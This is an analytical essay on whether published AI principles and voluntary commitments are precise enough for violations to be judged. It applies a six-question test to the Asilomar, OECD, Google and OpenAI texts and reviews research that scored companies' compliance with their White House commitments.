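# Are published AI principles specific enough for violations to be judged?

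## What does it take to judge that an AI principle has been violated?

AI principles are published statements about how people and organisations should develop and use artificial intelligence. Researchers, companies and governments have issued many of them since 2017, and *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) reports at least 84 initiatives that had produced some. Critics often accuse a company of breaking a principle it has endorsed, and the company usually denies it. Anyone can settle some of these disputes by looking up the answer, but others could continue indefinitely because nobody specified what would count as a violation.

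### Four kinds of document

People use the word "principles" for documents that have quite different purposes. A general declaration, such as the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, is a statement of values addressed to everyone or to a whole field. In a voluntary commitment, named companies sign a promise that has no legal force. Sixteen companies signed one such promise, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

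One of the promises the companies made in Seoul was to write a safety framework, a published policy on how a company will test its frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) and what it will do if they turn out to be dangerous. The first frameworks appeared in September 2023, and twelve companies had published one by the time METR compared them. Some laws oblige companies to follow their own frameworks, such as California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework or face civil penalties.

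A single document can mix firm duties with loose hopes, so the thing to examine is the clause.

### A test for a single clause

A clause is checkable if one can say in advance what evidence would show that somebody broke it. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar idea, the verifiable claim, which is a statement precise enough to be falsifiable and on which people can bring evidence and argument to bear. Neither idea requires certainty, but a checkable clause does need answers to six questions.

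1. Whom does the clause bind?
2. What must they do, or avoid doing?
3. What triggers the duty, that is, what condition brings it into force?
4. By when must they act?
5. What evidence would show a breach?
6. Who decides?

Here is the test applied to two invented clauses, one written like a general declaration and the other like a company policy.

| | "Developers should foster trust" | "The company will publish a test report before each release" |
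|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | All developers, with no list of who counts as one | One named company |
| What they must do | Foster trust, though whose trust, and in what, is open | Publish a test report |
| Trigger | None | Each release |
| Deadline | None | Before the release |
| Evidence of a breach | Unclear (opinion polls? a scandal?) | A release with no earlier report |
| Who decides | Nobody | Nobody named, but anyone can compare two dates |

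The trust clause does badly throughout. It lacks detail, and "trust" can also be read in ways that lead to opposite judgments. Suppose a developer publishes embarrassing test results and public confidence in its products drops. If trust means confidence, the developer has failed to foster it. But Brundage and colleagues wanted trust in AI to be "well-calibrated", so that people's confidence matches the available evidence, and on that reading the developer has done what the clause asks.

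Violations of the report clause are much easier to judge, though some cases remain unclear, such as whether a limited preview for a few hundred customers or a minor update to an old model counts as a release. A drafter could settle both cases by adding a one-line definition, but would have to write a different clause to settle what fostering trust requires.

Real publication duties work much like the invented one. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of company documents, lists six organisations, among them Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that had agreed to the Seoul commitments but had not yet published a framework when METR compiled the index. Anyone could repeat that check online. Two other entries needed some interpretation: IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without explaining how it would manage severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs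 on devices. Whether a missing framework breaks the commitment depends on the deadline.

### Why judgment fails

When nobody can reach a verdict, the cause is usually one of four, or several of them together.

The clause may be vague, meaning that it has no sharp boundary between what complies and what does not. *Example: "The company will test its models thoroughly", where no particular hour of testing turns a careless job into a thorough one.* The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* illustrates this with bald tyres. Losing one molecule of rubber never makes a tyre bald, yet tyres do go bald. A company can still clearly violate a vague clause. A tyre with no tread left is bald on any view, and a company that ran no tests has not tested thoroughly. But the clause does not settle the cases in between, where a company has done something and its critics think it should have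 done more.

The clause may instead be ambiguous, with two or more distinct readings, so the same conduct can violate it on one reading and comply on another. For example, in "The company will report its results before deployment", deployment could mean use by the company's own staff or sale to the public. More facts about the testing will not help, since both sides may agree on every fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) describes Smith v. United States, in which the court had to decide whether a man who trades a gun for drugs has "used" a firearm.

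Ambiguity is easy to confuse with a detail left open. The word "aunt" has one meaning, which covers both a mother's sister and a father's sister, and a speaker who says "my aunt" hasn't specified which. Likewise, "a test report" covers both a two-page report and a two-hundred-page one. A reader who gets two pages may reasonably feel cheated, but the company has published a test report, because the drafter left the length open.

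A third cause is that the evidence is private. For example, only a company's own records could confirm or refute the promise "We will not train our models on customers' messages". Careful drafting does not solve this. Brundage and colleagues listed promises that developers might make, ranging from a broad promise to act in line with society's interests to a specific promise to follow the developer's own data protocols. An outsider can check the specific promise hardly any better than the broad one, because the protocols operate inside the company. Brundage and colleagues therefore proposed institutional and technical remedies, such as third-party audits and audit trails.

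There may also be no adjudicator, meaning no person or body with recognised authority to decide whether a principle has been violated. For example, suppose two companies promise to share "serious" safety findings, and one withholds a finding it considers minor. If the other objects, nobody has the authority to settle the dispute. Mittelstadt thought this was one of the main differences between AI ethics and medical ethics, which also rests on a few abstract principles. Medicine has licensing schemes, ethics committees and professional boards that assess difficult cases and sanction bad conduct. He found nothing equivalent among AI developers, who interpret principles as they see fit.

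"Fairness" has most of these problems at once. Mittelstadt classed it among the "essentially contested concepts", whose meaning depends on the interpreter's political and philosophical beliefs, so two people can sincerely endorse fair AI and want incompatible systems.

When no violation has been shown, the reason matters. If the evidence is private, the company may be innocent or guilty, and an auditor with access to its records could find out. If the clause is ambiguous, or if it is vague and the conduct is a borderline case, the auditor could not reach a verdict, even with every record, until somebody decided what the clause requires.

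### Rules and standards

Lawmakers use vague wording on purpose, for reasons that also apply to AI. In the classic economic treatment, *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when they are given content. Lawmakers give a rule, such as a speed limit of 70 miles per hour, its content before people act. A standard, such as a ban on careless driving, gets its content when an adjudicator applies it to something a person has already done. Kaplow treats detail as a separate matter from timing, so a rule may be simple or complex.

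Rules typically take more effort to create than standards, because somebody has to work out the answers in advance. Standards take more effort to use, both for the person wondering what is allowed and for the adjudicator who must later decide. Kaplow argued that when people can easily find out how a rule applies to what they are planning, they are more likely to follow it than a standard whose content is decided after they have acted.

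*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) applies the distinction to frontier AI, using "principle" for what Kaplow called a standard. Its example of a principle is that frontier systems should be "safe and secure", and its example of a rule is that a developer must evaluate a system for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. Rules give developers more certainty and make regulators' jobs easier, but they also go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Because risks from frontier AI are poorly understood and many safety practices are still new, Schuett and colleagues recommended that governments start mostly with principles and move towards rules over time.

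That is a respectable defence of loose wording, and critics of vague AI principles should answer it. But the recommendation depended on regulators and third parties closely monitoring developers' compliance, and on governments urgently building up expertise. Under principle-based regulation, the company interprets the principle first and a regulator then checks whether its conduct is consistent with it. General declarations and most voluntary commitments are worded like standards but have no regulator to check the company's interpretation. A legal standard such as "reasonable care" works tolerably well because courts keep applying it and their decisions build up as precedent, whereas "safe and secure" remains vague if nobody does that work.

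### Obligation, precision and delegation

International lawyers know this situation well, since states also draft their own duties and often accept no court's jurisdiction. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) describes such arrangements along three dimensions. Obligation is the degree to which a commitment legally binds the parties. Precision is how unambiguously the wording defines the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation is how much authority the parties have given third parties to interpret and apply the commitment, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules. Each dimension can vary independently of the others.

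A clause can be precise without being binding, and the reverse. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an agreement on security and cooperation in Europe, was moderately precise, but the states that signed it specified that it was not a treaty under international law. The Vienna Convention of 1985 on the ozone layer created treaty obligations, but most were worded so generally that they amounted to encouragement. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol added exact and binding rules on the same subject, though it still delegated little authority.

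The same combinations are possible in AI. A company that puts the report clause in a voluntary policy makes a precise promise, but no statute requires the company to keep it. A duty to "take reasonable care" would be binding if a parliament imposed it on developers, though nobody can yet say exactly what they would have to do.

Delegating interpretation to courts or officials can make up for imprecise rules. The competition rules in the founding treaty of the European Economic Community were mostly imprecise, but European courts and officials developed them into a rich body of law over the years. Abbott and colleagues observed that without such courts or officials, the actors whose conduct is at issue usually end up interpreting the norm themselves. They also found treaty provisions that were too general for anyone to assess compliance meaningfully. They attributed this more to deliberate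 choice than to bad drafting, since vague wording is often all that the parties will agree to.

A precise rule can still be lenient. Abbott and colleagues borrowed an example from the legal scholar Fred Schauer, in which drivers who would normally do 50 miles per hour may slow down for a sign reading "drive slowly" but ignore a limit of 55. Similarly, a company could promise in its safety framework to stop training when a model reaches a threshold, meaning a stated level of capability, but set that threshold far above anything it expects to build. The clause would pass the six-part test without constraining the company. Precise drafting can also specify how a party may withdraw from a commitment. Most arms control treaties let a state withdraw once the state itself decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

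### Letter, spirit and inconsistency

Accusers use "violated" for at least three different complaints. The first is that a company broke the letter of a clause, by doing something the words forbid or failing to do something they require. The second is that it broke the spirit of a clause, by complying with the words but defeating their purpose. The third is that its conduct conflicts with what its leaders have said publicly in interviews, essays or earlier policies, although no clause in force covers the matter.

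A company that publishes a full and candid report one day after release has violated the wording of the report clause but done little harm to its purpose. Publishing a single page without results an hour before release would satisfy the wording and defeat the purpose. A third company might publish an excellent report on time, having halved its testing period while its chief executive told interviewers that safety always comes before speed. The complaint against this company may be the most serious of the three, but it concerns candour, because the company has complied with the clause.

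The letter and spirit of a rule are harder to separate than this suggests. In Garner v Burr, a 1951 English case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, Lawrence Burr had fitted iron wheels to his chicken coop and towed it down the road behind a tractor. The law made it an offence to use a "vehicle" on a road without pneumatic tyres. The magistrates acquitted him, apparently because a chicken coop is not a vehicle. The appeal court held that the coop was a vehicle for the purposes of the Act, because the regulations were partly meant to protect road surfaces and iron wheels were liable to damage them. The judges used the purpose of the regulations to decide what the word meant, not to override it. The magistrates' decision also had a sound principle behind it, that nobody should be convicted of a crime under words that do not clearly cover what he did. The law at the time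 quite possibly allowed either answer, and the dispute ended because the appeal court had the authority to settle it. When a critic reads an AI company's promise by its purpose and the company reads it by its words, both may be reading honestly, and there is usually no such court to decide between them.

A more practical difficulty with charges of inconsistency is that companies rewrite their policies. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, from version 1.0 in September 2023 to version 3.4. A critic who judges conduct in 2026 by the 2023 text may show that the company changed its policy, and may have good grounds to object to the change. But to show a breach, the critic has to quote the version in force when the conduct occurred.

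## Which clauses of the general AI declarations can be checked?

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) are a natural first case for the six questions because they came early and influenced many later declarations. The institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, drew up the 23 principles around a conference at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. The public copy shows 5,720 signatures. Signing expresses support, and no clause begins "we, the signatories, will", so it is unclear whether a signatory who acts against a principle has broken a promise or only changed their mind.

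### The 23 Asilomar principles

The table lists the principles that answer each question, on a fairly generous reading.

| Question | Principles that answer it | Number out of 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | 5 (teams developing AI), 9 (designers and builders), 16 (humans), 19 ("we") | 4 |
| What must they do? | 2 (fund research on beneficial use), 7 (make the causes of harm discoverable), 8 (explain a system's part in a court decision), 12 (let people access and control their data) | 4 |
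| What triggers the duty? | 2 (an investment), 7 (a harm), 8 (use in a court decision), 13 (use of personal data), 22 (building self-improving systems), 23 (building superintelligence) | 6 |
| By when? | None | 0 |
| What evidence would show a breach? | 2, 7, 8 and 12, but only for a total failure | 4 |
| Who decides? | 8, in part | 1 |

Another reader might classify a few entries differently. Principle 3, for example, calls for "constructive and healthy exchange" between AI researchers and policy-makers, which names two groups but doesn't specify which must initiate the exchange. But no principle passes all six questions under any reading.

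Most of the principles describe how things such as AI systems, prosperity or an arms race should be, without naming who is responsible for them. Under principle 6, for example, AI systems should be safe and secure. If a hospital's diagnostic tool is neither, the fault might lie with the company that trained the model, the firm that built a product on it, or the hospital. Four principles do name somebody, but two of them use "humans" and "we", which include everyone. The other two, principles 5 and 9, single out developers. Under principle 5, developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and critics have accused companies of ignoring it.

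Principle 9 is the least checkable of the 23. It calls the people who design and build advanced AI "stakeholders in the moral implications" of what their systems do and how others use them, and says they have a duty and a chance to influence those implications. Builders remain stakeholders however badly they behave, so it is hard to think of any conduct that would break the principle.

Nineteen principles use the weaker verb "should", principle 9 uses neither "should" nor "must", and only principles 13, 21 and 22 use "must". Each of those three also includes a qualifier that leaves room for dispute over whether it has been violated. Uses of personal data must not "unreasonably" curtail liberty. Efforts to plan for and reduce risks must be "commensurate with their expected impact". Self-improving systems must be subject to "strict" safety and control measures, and people have argued over the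 word "strict".

The requirement that effort be "commensurate" with expected impact is hard to check because the principle doesn't specify whose expectation counts. Suppose a company spends 5% of its budget on preventing catastrophes. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in ten thousand may find that generous, while one who puts it at one in ten may find it far too little, even if they agree on exactly what the company spent. An auditor would have to choose between their estimates before judging whether the company had complied.

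Under Principle 6, AI systems should be safe and secure, and "verifiably so where applicable and feasible". Nobody yet knows how to prove that a large model, the kind of system people most want verified, will behave safely in every situation. A developer who skips the proof can therefore say that it wasn't feasible, and will often be right.

Principle 8 comes closest to being checkable. When an autonomous system is involved in a judicial decision, it "should provide a satisfactory explanation auditable by a competent human authority". This specifies when the principle applies, what the system must provide and who can check it. For example, a judge might consult a computer-generated risk score before setting bail. If the vendor treats the formula as a trade secret and gives the court only a number, there is no explanation, so the principle is violated however one reads "satisfactory". If the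 vendor supplies a two-page list of factors, compliance depends on whether the list has to satisfy the defendant, the judge or a statistician.

The vendor could also argue that a score doesn't come from an "autonomous system" if the judge is free to ignore it. The principle doesn't specify whether the vendor or the court owes the explanation, or which authority is competent to audit it. A court administration could close all these gaps in a paragraph. Principle 8 is probably easier to check than the others because it concerns courts, where people already have to give reasons and somebody already reviews them.

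### The OECD principles

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is more specific about whom it addresses. It contains five principles for everyone involved with AI and five recommendations for governments. Most of the duties in the principles fall on "AI actors", meaning anyone who plays an active role in the life of an AI system, from design to retirement. The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, last revised the text in May 2024. *Evolving with innovation*, an OECD article about that update, reports that 47 jurisdictions had endorsed it by then.

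Under the easiest clause to check, AI actors should provide information "to make stakeholders aware of their interactions with AI systems". A company that presents its customer-service chatbot as a human has not met this clause. The hardest clause to check is probably the opening one, under which "stakeholders should proactively engage in responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI". The text defines stakeholders as everybody involved in or affected by AI, so the duty applies even to a person whose loan application an algorithm has rejected.

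Qualifiers appear throughout the document. The five principles refer to the state of the art four times, and most duties also depend on context, role or feasibility. This is reasonable, because a two-person start-up cannot do what Google does. But an accused company can usually reply that its conduct suited its role and context, and the accuser will find little in the text to rebut that.

An OECD recommendation has no legal force, though it carries an expectation that the governments endorsing it "will do their best" to implement it. The text only "calls on" companies, which have not endorsed it, to apply the principles, so a company that ignores them has not broken a promise of its own.

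One clause does pass nearly the whole test, and it applies to the OECD's own staff work. It requires the Digital Policy Committee, made up of delegates from member governments, to report on how governments are implementing the recommendation. The first report is due within five years of the recommendation's revision, and later ones at least every ten years. The 2019 version set a similar deadline of five years after adoption, which fell on 22 May 2024. The committee's report is dated 24 April 2024, so anyone can check that it met the deadline.

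That report (OECD, 2024) also shows how the OECD monitors its principles. Twice a year the OECD invites officials in 70 jurisdictions to describe their AI policies, and it publishes the answers in a database. By January 2024 the database held 1,020 initiatives, 850 of them from the EU and the 46 governments that had endorsed the principles. The OECD added a questionnaire for the five-year review. The report goes through the principles, lists examples of what governments have done, and repeatedly concludes that "evidence indicates progress". Neither its executive summary nor its conclusions identify a breach.

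The OECD's method seems unlikely to find a violation, because governments describe their own policies and the OECD counts the initiatives. Its database lists a French scheme to help small firms adopt AI under inclusive growth, and a Dutch inquiry into the causes of discrimination by AI under fairness. If a government reported twenty such projects while one of its ministries ran a biased benefits system, the database would show only the projects. Some governments asked for better ways to monitor and report progress, and some said their main difficulty was turning such high-level principles into practical measures.

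### Google and OpenAI

A company's own principles at least make clear whom they bind. In February 2025, Google replaced its 2018 principles, which had included a pledge about weapons, with the current version of *Our AI Principles*. Google (2025) explained that AI had become a general-purpose technology with billions of users, and that bodies such as the G7 had made progress on governing it.

Google's 2025 rewrite of its AI principles changed the grammar as well as the content. The 2018 principles, reproduced in short form in *Principles of AI Governance and Ethics Should Apply to All Technologies* (Lin, 2019), opened with a promise: "We will assess AI applications in view of the following objectives." One objective was that AI should "be built and tested for safety". The 2025 text has eleven items under three headings, and none of them contains "will", "should" or "must". They begin with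 words like "developing", "investing" and "employing". Read literally, they describe what Google already does. A critic can still argue that the description is false, but can no longer point to a sentence in which Google commits to doing something.

Google's commitment to "respecting intellectual property rights" is the easiest to check, because the law defines those rights and courts rule on them. A judgment that Google had infringed a copyright would be good evidence that it had broken this commitment, although the court would be applying copyright law and would have no reason to mention Google's principles. The aim of "enabling humanity to achieve its most ambitious and beneficial goals" is the hardest to check, because it would be difficult to name a date on which Google had failed to meet it.

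Google publishes its own reports on how it applies its AI principles. Two of its executives introduced the latest one in *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026). *The uselessness of AI ethics* (Munn, 2022) recounts that in 2019 Google announced an advisory council of outside philosophers, engineers and policy experts to review whether its projects violated the principles. The council would have had no power to stop a project, and Google had already dissolved it by the time Lin wrote in April 2019.

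OpenAI's 2018 Charter is worded much more like a contract. It uses forms of the verb "commit" five times and defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Its most checkable clause is a promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first, since the Charter names both the act and a typical trigger. The least checkable is probably "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must put another party's interests first. That party can usually go to court if the fiduciary fails to do so, but nobody represents humanity as a whole in court, and there is no agreed list of its interests.

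In the Charter, OpenAI also committed to providing public goods, which "today" included publishing most of its AI research. But it added that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce such publishing, so a decline in publishing does not by itself show that OpenAI broke its promise.

It is unclear whether the Charter still applies. In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive set out five new principles in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026): democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. That June, OpenAI (2026) said in its public policy agenda that these five guide its work, but the Charter was still on its website in August. Heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) described the new text as a rewriting of the company's principles, with more attention to present-day questions of power and less to a future AGI. But Altman didn't mention the Charter,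 so a critic who wants to quote the version in force has no official guidance on which text to use.

Altman promises that "we will be transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change". Outsiders can check this fairly well by comparing saved copies of the web pages and seeing whether OpenAI explained the differences. The April text is an awkward first test. It has a date and some general reasons for adapting, but no list of what changed and no account of what became of the older commitments. Whether this is a breach depends on whether the Charter's commitments were "operating principles", a term Altman left undefined. Nobody could test his statement that "we want a future where everyone can have an excellent life", because it reports a wish.

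OpenAI has since proposed something closer to a rule. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that AI companies would agree on the limits and that each step up in capability would require safeguards first. This roughly defines a trigger (a step up in capability) and a duty (having safeguards in place first). Other companies have not agreed to the proposal, and OpenAI calls it a starting point.

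### Too abstract to guide or to bind

Scholars had criticised documents like these for years before OpenAI published its latest one. They argued that the principles are too abstract to guide anyone's actions and that people who ignore them face no consequences.

Mittelstadt made the more careful case for the first charge. Someone has to translate a principle into working norms, and then into requirements for a particular system. Each step involves a new moral choice that agreement on the original principle doesn't justify. For example, engineers at a company that has endorsed fairness might be building software to screen job applicants. They could select the same share of men and women for interviews, or make the error rate the same for both groups, but in general they cannot do both. Endorsing fairness doesn't settle that choice, so a clause specific enough to check no longer has the consensus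 that made the principle look authoritative.

Munn went further and called AI principles "meaningless" because their key terms are contested, "isolated" because the industry and the degrees that feed it pay little attention to ethics, and "toothless" because violations have no consequences. He cited an experiment in which McNamara and colleagues explicitly instructed software engineering students and professional developers to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional body. The participants' decisions did not differ discernibly from those of a control group. He also cited interviews at five companies involved in AI development, where everyone agreed that ethics was important but said that their development work took no account of it.

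These findings count against the hope that publishing principles will change behaviour by itself. They don't show that the principles would do nothing if a manager or regulator insisted on them. "Meaningless" is also too strong, because a vague word still has clear cases. A term like sustainability is certainly elastic, and Munn thought it "can mean whatever you need it to mean", but the chatbot that poses as Emma violates the OECD's transparency principle on any reasonable reading.

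The second charge is harder to answer. Munn cited Hagendorff's survey of 22 sets of guidelines, none of which had any means of enforcement, and Nemitz's argument that companies benefit when talk of ethics delays legislation. The lack of enforcement is plain from the documents. The claim about delay needs more evidence than Munn gave, because nobody knows how soon legislatures would have acted otherwise. California and the EU have since passed AI laws, though critics can fairly say they might have done so earlier.

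Lin, a cybersecurity scholar at Stanford, complained instead that these principles say nothing particular about AI, since they read just as well with "technology" in its place. That is mostly true of the Asilomar principles he listed, which were only the middle group, numbers 6 to 18. It is much less true of principle 22, since few other technologies might redesign themselves. Lin's more useful point was that such broad principles direct attention to whoever interprets them. He considered candidates from senior managers and programmers to customers, elected representatives and the United Nations, and found that one could argue for or against any of them.

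### The other Asilomar conference

The AI conference met at Asilomar, where scientists had held meetings on genetic engineering in the 1970s. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, compare the AI conference with those meetings. In 1974 a committee of biologists called for a voluntary halt to experiments that spliced together DNA from different organisms. In February 1975 about 140 scientists, with a few lawyers and journalists, spent four days working out how the research could safely resume. They recommended physical and biological barriers to contain the new organisms. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned those recommendations into guidelines for the research it funded.

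People often cite the 1975 Asilomar rules on recombinant DNA as a success for self-regulation, and they were well drafted. They covered a narrow set of hazards that laboratories could act on. An inspector can see whether a laboratory has a barrier, and by the following year a funding body, the National Institutes of Health, had adopted the rules. The 2017 Asilomar AI Principles cover everything from privacy to superintelligence, and no equivalent funder was ready to adopt them, since private companies pay for most frontier AI themselves.

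Blue and Hogan also criticize the first Asilomar conference, held in 1975. They argue that its model lets the people who develop a technology, and who may profit from it, decide which risks are discussed, while the public and its regulators have to catch up. When many of the 1975 participants met again in 2000 with ethicists, lawyers and officials, the group agreed that the original model no longer suited the times, partly because commercial interests in genetics had created conflicts of interest. The AI conference, in Blue and Hogan's view, repeated the old faults by being invitation-only, promoting concern for the far future over other priorities, and strengthening industry's hold on AI governance.

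The study helps to explain the gaps in the table above but cannot settle what caused them. People who draft duties for themselves have little incentive to specify who must act, by when and on whose judgment. But sincere academics and executives who disagree about a great deal would also produce vague text, because they could all sign it. Blue and Hogan also identify some faults in the wording that are unrelated to motive. For example, Principle 12 gives people rights over data that they "generate" but omits data that others collect about them, a large omission in one of the few clauses that grant anything definite.

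### What defenders can say

The most modest defence of declarations is that they set a direction. Lin thought that even lip service to principles was better than disavowing them through silence, and Mittelstadt accepted that principles can focus public debate on a common set of issues. Declarations also give critics something to quote. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. As Blue and Hogan describe, the Institute cited Asilomar principle 20, on planning for advanced AI with "commensurate care and resources", and complained that planning on this scale was not happening.

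That amounted to an accusation of breach, but nobody could rule on it, for the reason already given about "commensurate". The letter's own demand was much more specific. It asked all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, so the Future of Life Institute could evidently write a clause that specified an actor, an act and a duration. Thousands of people, including some leading figures in AI, had signed the vague principle, but the laboratories had never promised to pause, so they broke no commitment by carrying on.

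The second answer is that loose wording makes agreement possible, and even shallow agreement is useful. Governments that endorsed the OECD principles told the OECD that a shared text had helped them to shape national policies and keep them compatible with one another. Mittelstadt would reply that the compromise hides a disagreement that comes back later. These points can both be true. Forty-seven jurisdictions can use the same vocabulary and still need to argue about what fairness requires in a hiring tool, though the shared vocabulary may make the argument more productive. But on this defence a declaration is a basis for negotiation, and accusers are wrong to treat it as a finished rule.

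The third answer is that the vagueness is temporary, because legislators and officials later turn principles into rules, as the National Institutes of Health did after 1975.

The Asilomar AI Principles give this answer little support. In 2023 California's legislature supported them as guiding values in a resolution, ACR 96. *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the resolution as enacted. According to the text on LegiScan, which tracks legislation, the resolution reproduces all 23 principles, with no change except an extra comma in principle 12. The legislature had the power to define "strict" and "satisfactory", but six years after the principles were published it copied both words without defining them.

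The OECD principles have done better, most clearly with their definition of "AI system". The OECD revised it in November 2023 and reports that the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI both adopted the revised version. A definition imposes no duty, but it determines which systems a duty covers, and readers can trace this one from a non-binding recommendation into binding law.

The clause about making people aware that they are dealing with AI also has a more precise counterpart in the EU's AI Act. The OECD's 2019 version said that AI actors should provide meaningful information for this purpose, "appropriate to the context". The AI Act requires companies that provide systems intended to interact with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. The Act specifies who must act and when, and gives public authorities the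 power to enforce the duty. People can still dispute what is "obvious", but only over whether a reasonable person would have realised this.

It is unclear whether the OECD clause caused the EU rule. The OECD lists the Act's transparency duties among examples of government action on its transparency principle, but the same list includes a 2016 French law requiring transparency about the algorithms government uses, which is three years older than the principle. Some of these rules would surely exist even if the OECD had never written about AI. The EU's legislators borrowed the OECD's definition, so they were working with its text and some influence on the disclosure duty is plausible, but the list is not enough to establish it.

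Even if the declaration strongly influenced the Act, the legislators had to add a named provider, a binding duty and an authority to enforce it, all of which the declaration lacked. Someone who encounters the chatbot Emma in Europe would therefore do better to cite the Act than the declaration.

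## How have researchers scored whether companies kept voluntary commitments?

Voluntary commitments do better than most declarations on the first of the six questions, because each comes with a list of the companies that signed it. Researchers can therefore score each company on whether it kept its commitments. Two detailed attempts cover the promises that 16 companies made to the White House starting in 2023 and a 2024 accord on AI in elections. In both cases, the researchers had to write much of the scoring criteria themselves.

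### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made eight voluntary commitments on AI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed in September, and Apple in July 2024. The White House called the commitments "an important bridge to government action", and the companies said they intended to keep them until regulations on the same issues came into force. In brief, they promised to:

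1. test models by deliberately trying to make them misbehave ("red-teaming"), using both their own staff and outside experts;
2. share information about risks with other companies and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, against theft and leaks;
4. reward outsiders for finding and reporting weaknesses;
5. watermark AI-generated audio and images, or otherwise record where they came from;
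6. report publicly on what their models can do, where they fall short and what people should use them for;
7. research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. develop AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, such as cancer and climate change.

A document accompanying the official fact sheet limits these promises to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", as CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out. The fact sheet alone gives the impression that they cover all of a company's AI systems. The "current" frontier could mean that of July 2023, since the document names GPT-4, Claude 2 and other models of that summer. It could also mean a frontier that moves as models improve, in which case the promises would not cover a new model slightly less powerful than the best on the market. For the companies that signed in September, the White House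 changed the limit to models more powerful than the company's own most advanced one.

### From promise to score

In 2025 Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They thought the commitments as written gave no way to decide whether a company had done enough, so they divided the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators, between two and seven for each commitment. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, which made 480 pairs of judgments, and the whole team discussed the disagreements. They used only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, leaving out leaks, press reports and outside analysis. This was partly for fairness, since each company could then control its own score by deciding what to publish.

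The third commitment, on model weights, shows how the scoring worked. Wang and colleagues explain each score in a longer version of the paper, and their reasons for Anthropic's scores follow.

| What the commitment requires | What they found | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the weights in "an appropriately secure environment" | Anthropic described security measures aimed at protecting weights, including controls that require two people | 1 |
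| A "robust insider threat detection program", consistent with how the company protects its most valuable secrets | Anthropic's safety framework indicates that it has an insider risk programme | 1 |
| Limiting access to the weights to people whose job requires it | The framework discusses tools for managing access, but does not specifically mention restricting access to weights | 0 |

The highest score any company got on this commitment was two points out of three. OpenAI and Microsoft also got two, but they missed the point for insider threats and earned the one for access.

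The scorers had to decide several things that the text left open. The commitment calls for a "robust" programme, but outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic's was robust, so the scorers gave it the point for having one. They were stricter about access. Anthropic got no credit because it had not written that it used its tools for managing access on its most valuable files, although a company with such tools probably does.

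Some indicators are stricter than the promises they measure. The companies promised only to "work toward" sharing information with governments, but Wang and colleagues gave the point for sharing information that was not public. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned it, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. A company still negotiating such an agreement would have scored zero even though it had kept its promise as worded.

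They also chose to look at each company's flagship model as of the end of 2024 and to count all 30 indicators equally. As a result, public reporting, which has seven indicators, counts three and a half times as much as rewarding outsiders for reports, which has two. Giving the eight commitments equal weight would lower the overall average in the longer version from 52% to 48%.

The two scorers worked together and had helped write the criteria, but they initially agreed on only 363 of the 480 judgments, or 75.6%. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement and blame much of the disagreement on ambiguous wording in the commitments. "Substantial" is a little generous, because about half the final scores were ones, so two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time.

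### The results

The average score was 53.3%, though the paper's abstract gives 54%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80.0%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple scored lowest with 13.3%, or four indicators, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, against 44.6% for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suggest that the commitments suited the first group's business better. The first group's two extra months can hardly explain the gap. They also found that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety at the leading developers, averaged 74.4%, while everyone else averaged 40.7%. The two findings are nearly the same, because the first group consists of the forum's six members plus Inflection, which scored 36.7%.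 Part of the gap between members and non-members also comes from the scoring, because forum membership was enough to earn two of the 30 points, on sharing information. This could account for up to a fifth of that gap.

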